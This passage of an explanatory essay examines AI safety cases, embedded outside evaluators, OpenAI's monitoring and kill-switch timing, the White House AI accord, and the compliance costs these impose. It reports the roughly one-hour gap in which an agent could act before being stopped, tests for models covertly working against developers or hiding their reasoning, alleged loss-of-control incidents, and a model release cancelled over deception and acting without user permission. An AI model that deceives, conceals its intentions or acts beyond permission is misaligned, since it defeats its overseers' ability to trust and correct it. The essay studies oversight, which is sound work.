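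The company also built a control that can stop research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Someone has to give that order first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes targets under which an alert should go out within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitoring system first detected a concern. A regulator would want to know what an agent can do in an hour, and how long staff take when a hundred alerts arrive together.

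By the start of December, OpenAI's leaders had gone further and proposed that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

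### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Outside evaluators could check such figures if companies gave them access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

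Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This rule is reasonable because a consultant who depends on a client for other work has a reason to soften criticism of that client.

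thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. METR will first examine misaligned behaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety-case documents, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will have a team of six at the company for four months.

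Apollo's task shows how outsiders can test an assurance case. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. The last claim supports the two before it. If a model could hide its intentions, a clean record in tests and internal use would be weak evidence, so a defeater for the last claim would weaken most of the case.

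The agreements fall short of the promised employee-level access. The evaluators can't access OpenAI's internal chat, can speak only to certain people, and aren't tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

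Formal access is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its new agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single-page document that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord*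 notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both announce that they had passed, even if their auditors had asked different questions.

The signatories agreed on dates only in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but contracts that the companies negotiate themselves will determine whether the auditor may examine and publish what matters.

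Without agreed reporting, disputes about incidents have partly moved to court. According to ITPro, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The count is alarming, but outsiders can't turn it into a rate without knowing the number and length of the runs.

### Whether assurance cases become paperwork

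Critics of assurance cases argue that a company usually decides to deploy first and then looks for evidence to support the decision, and that the length of the resulting document makes a weak argument harder to spot. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

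Bloomfield and Rushby address this with an approach called Assurance 2.0, which requires authors to record defeaters explicitly, weigh evidence by probability and keep the case up to date. This should help because a reader can see which doubts the authors considered and how they answered them. But authors can choose defeaters that are easy to answer. In the burst-main example, the company might have discussed the colour of the water at length without mentioning how many cars its remote staff could help.

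OpenAI describes independent review as a protection against "self-confirmation". Before the company released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, METR (2025) reviewed the company's experiments on whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous, and made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI set the review's narrow scope, and METR needed its approval to publish an account of it.

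The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing in that role. He still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind writers of their purpose. The disaster shows that a written case and an independent adviser don't guarantee safety. It can't show how often safety cases work, because nobody investigates the accidents they prevent.

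Even a reviewer with full access must rely on imperfect tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Organising the evidence well can help a regulator see this weakness, but it doesn't make the tests any better.

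A better sign that a review is real is that it sometimes stops a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go ahead without the user's permission. This shows that the company can stop a release, at least when another model is already on sale. OpenAI published its first guidelines on safety cases at about the same time, so the cancellation isn't evidence for safety cases in particular.

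Regulators could gather stronger evidence by planting mistakes. Suppose an inspector secretly adds ten to a draft case, and the reviewers find eight of them along with 12 genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft contained about 15 genuine mistakes, and about three remain. If the reviewers had found only two of the ten planted mistakes, their approval would mean very little. On the present evidence, the critics are right about cases that the developer both writes and judges, and the reply is convincing only where outsiders can choose their questions, publish the answers and delay the decision.

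### Whether the demands protect large companies

Another objection is that only rich companies can afford all this. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to Help Net Security, and stricter security has delayed the company's research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that such overhead makes it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

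Fixed costs favour large companies, but a percentage cost by itself doesn't, because a smaller company would pay a smaller amount. Suppose that writing a safety case and paying for an outside review together cost $5 million regardless of the developer's size, and monitoring adds 20% to computing costs. A company that spends $1 billion on computing would pay $205 million, or 20.5% of its computing budget, while one that spends $10 million would pay $7 million, or 70%.

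Evidence from another field suggests the worry is reasonable. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the supplier market became more concentrated. A privacy law for websites is only a loose comparison, and nobody has yet had time to measure how safety cases affect competition between AI developers.

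Weak rules can also favour large companies. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that common standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. That applies to small careful companies too. But a large company that helps to write the standards may choose measures that suit its own systems. This is a good reason not to base a threshold on figures that only one company can calculate.

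The regulator can reduce the fixed costs by producing shared evidence. A city could publish how often its traffic lights fail and its roads flood, so that robotaxi companies don't each have to research this. It could also run a single emergency drill for all operators. The remaining requirements should grow with exposure. A company with 20 cars can't match Waymo's 271 million miles, and shouldn't have to before it carries its first passengers. But it can state its operating conditions, keep a surprise log and show that its staff could help all 20 cars at once.
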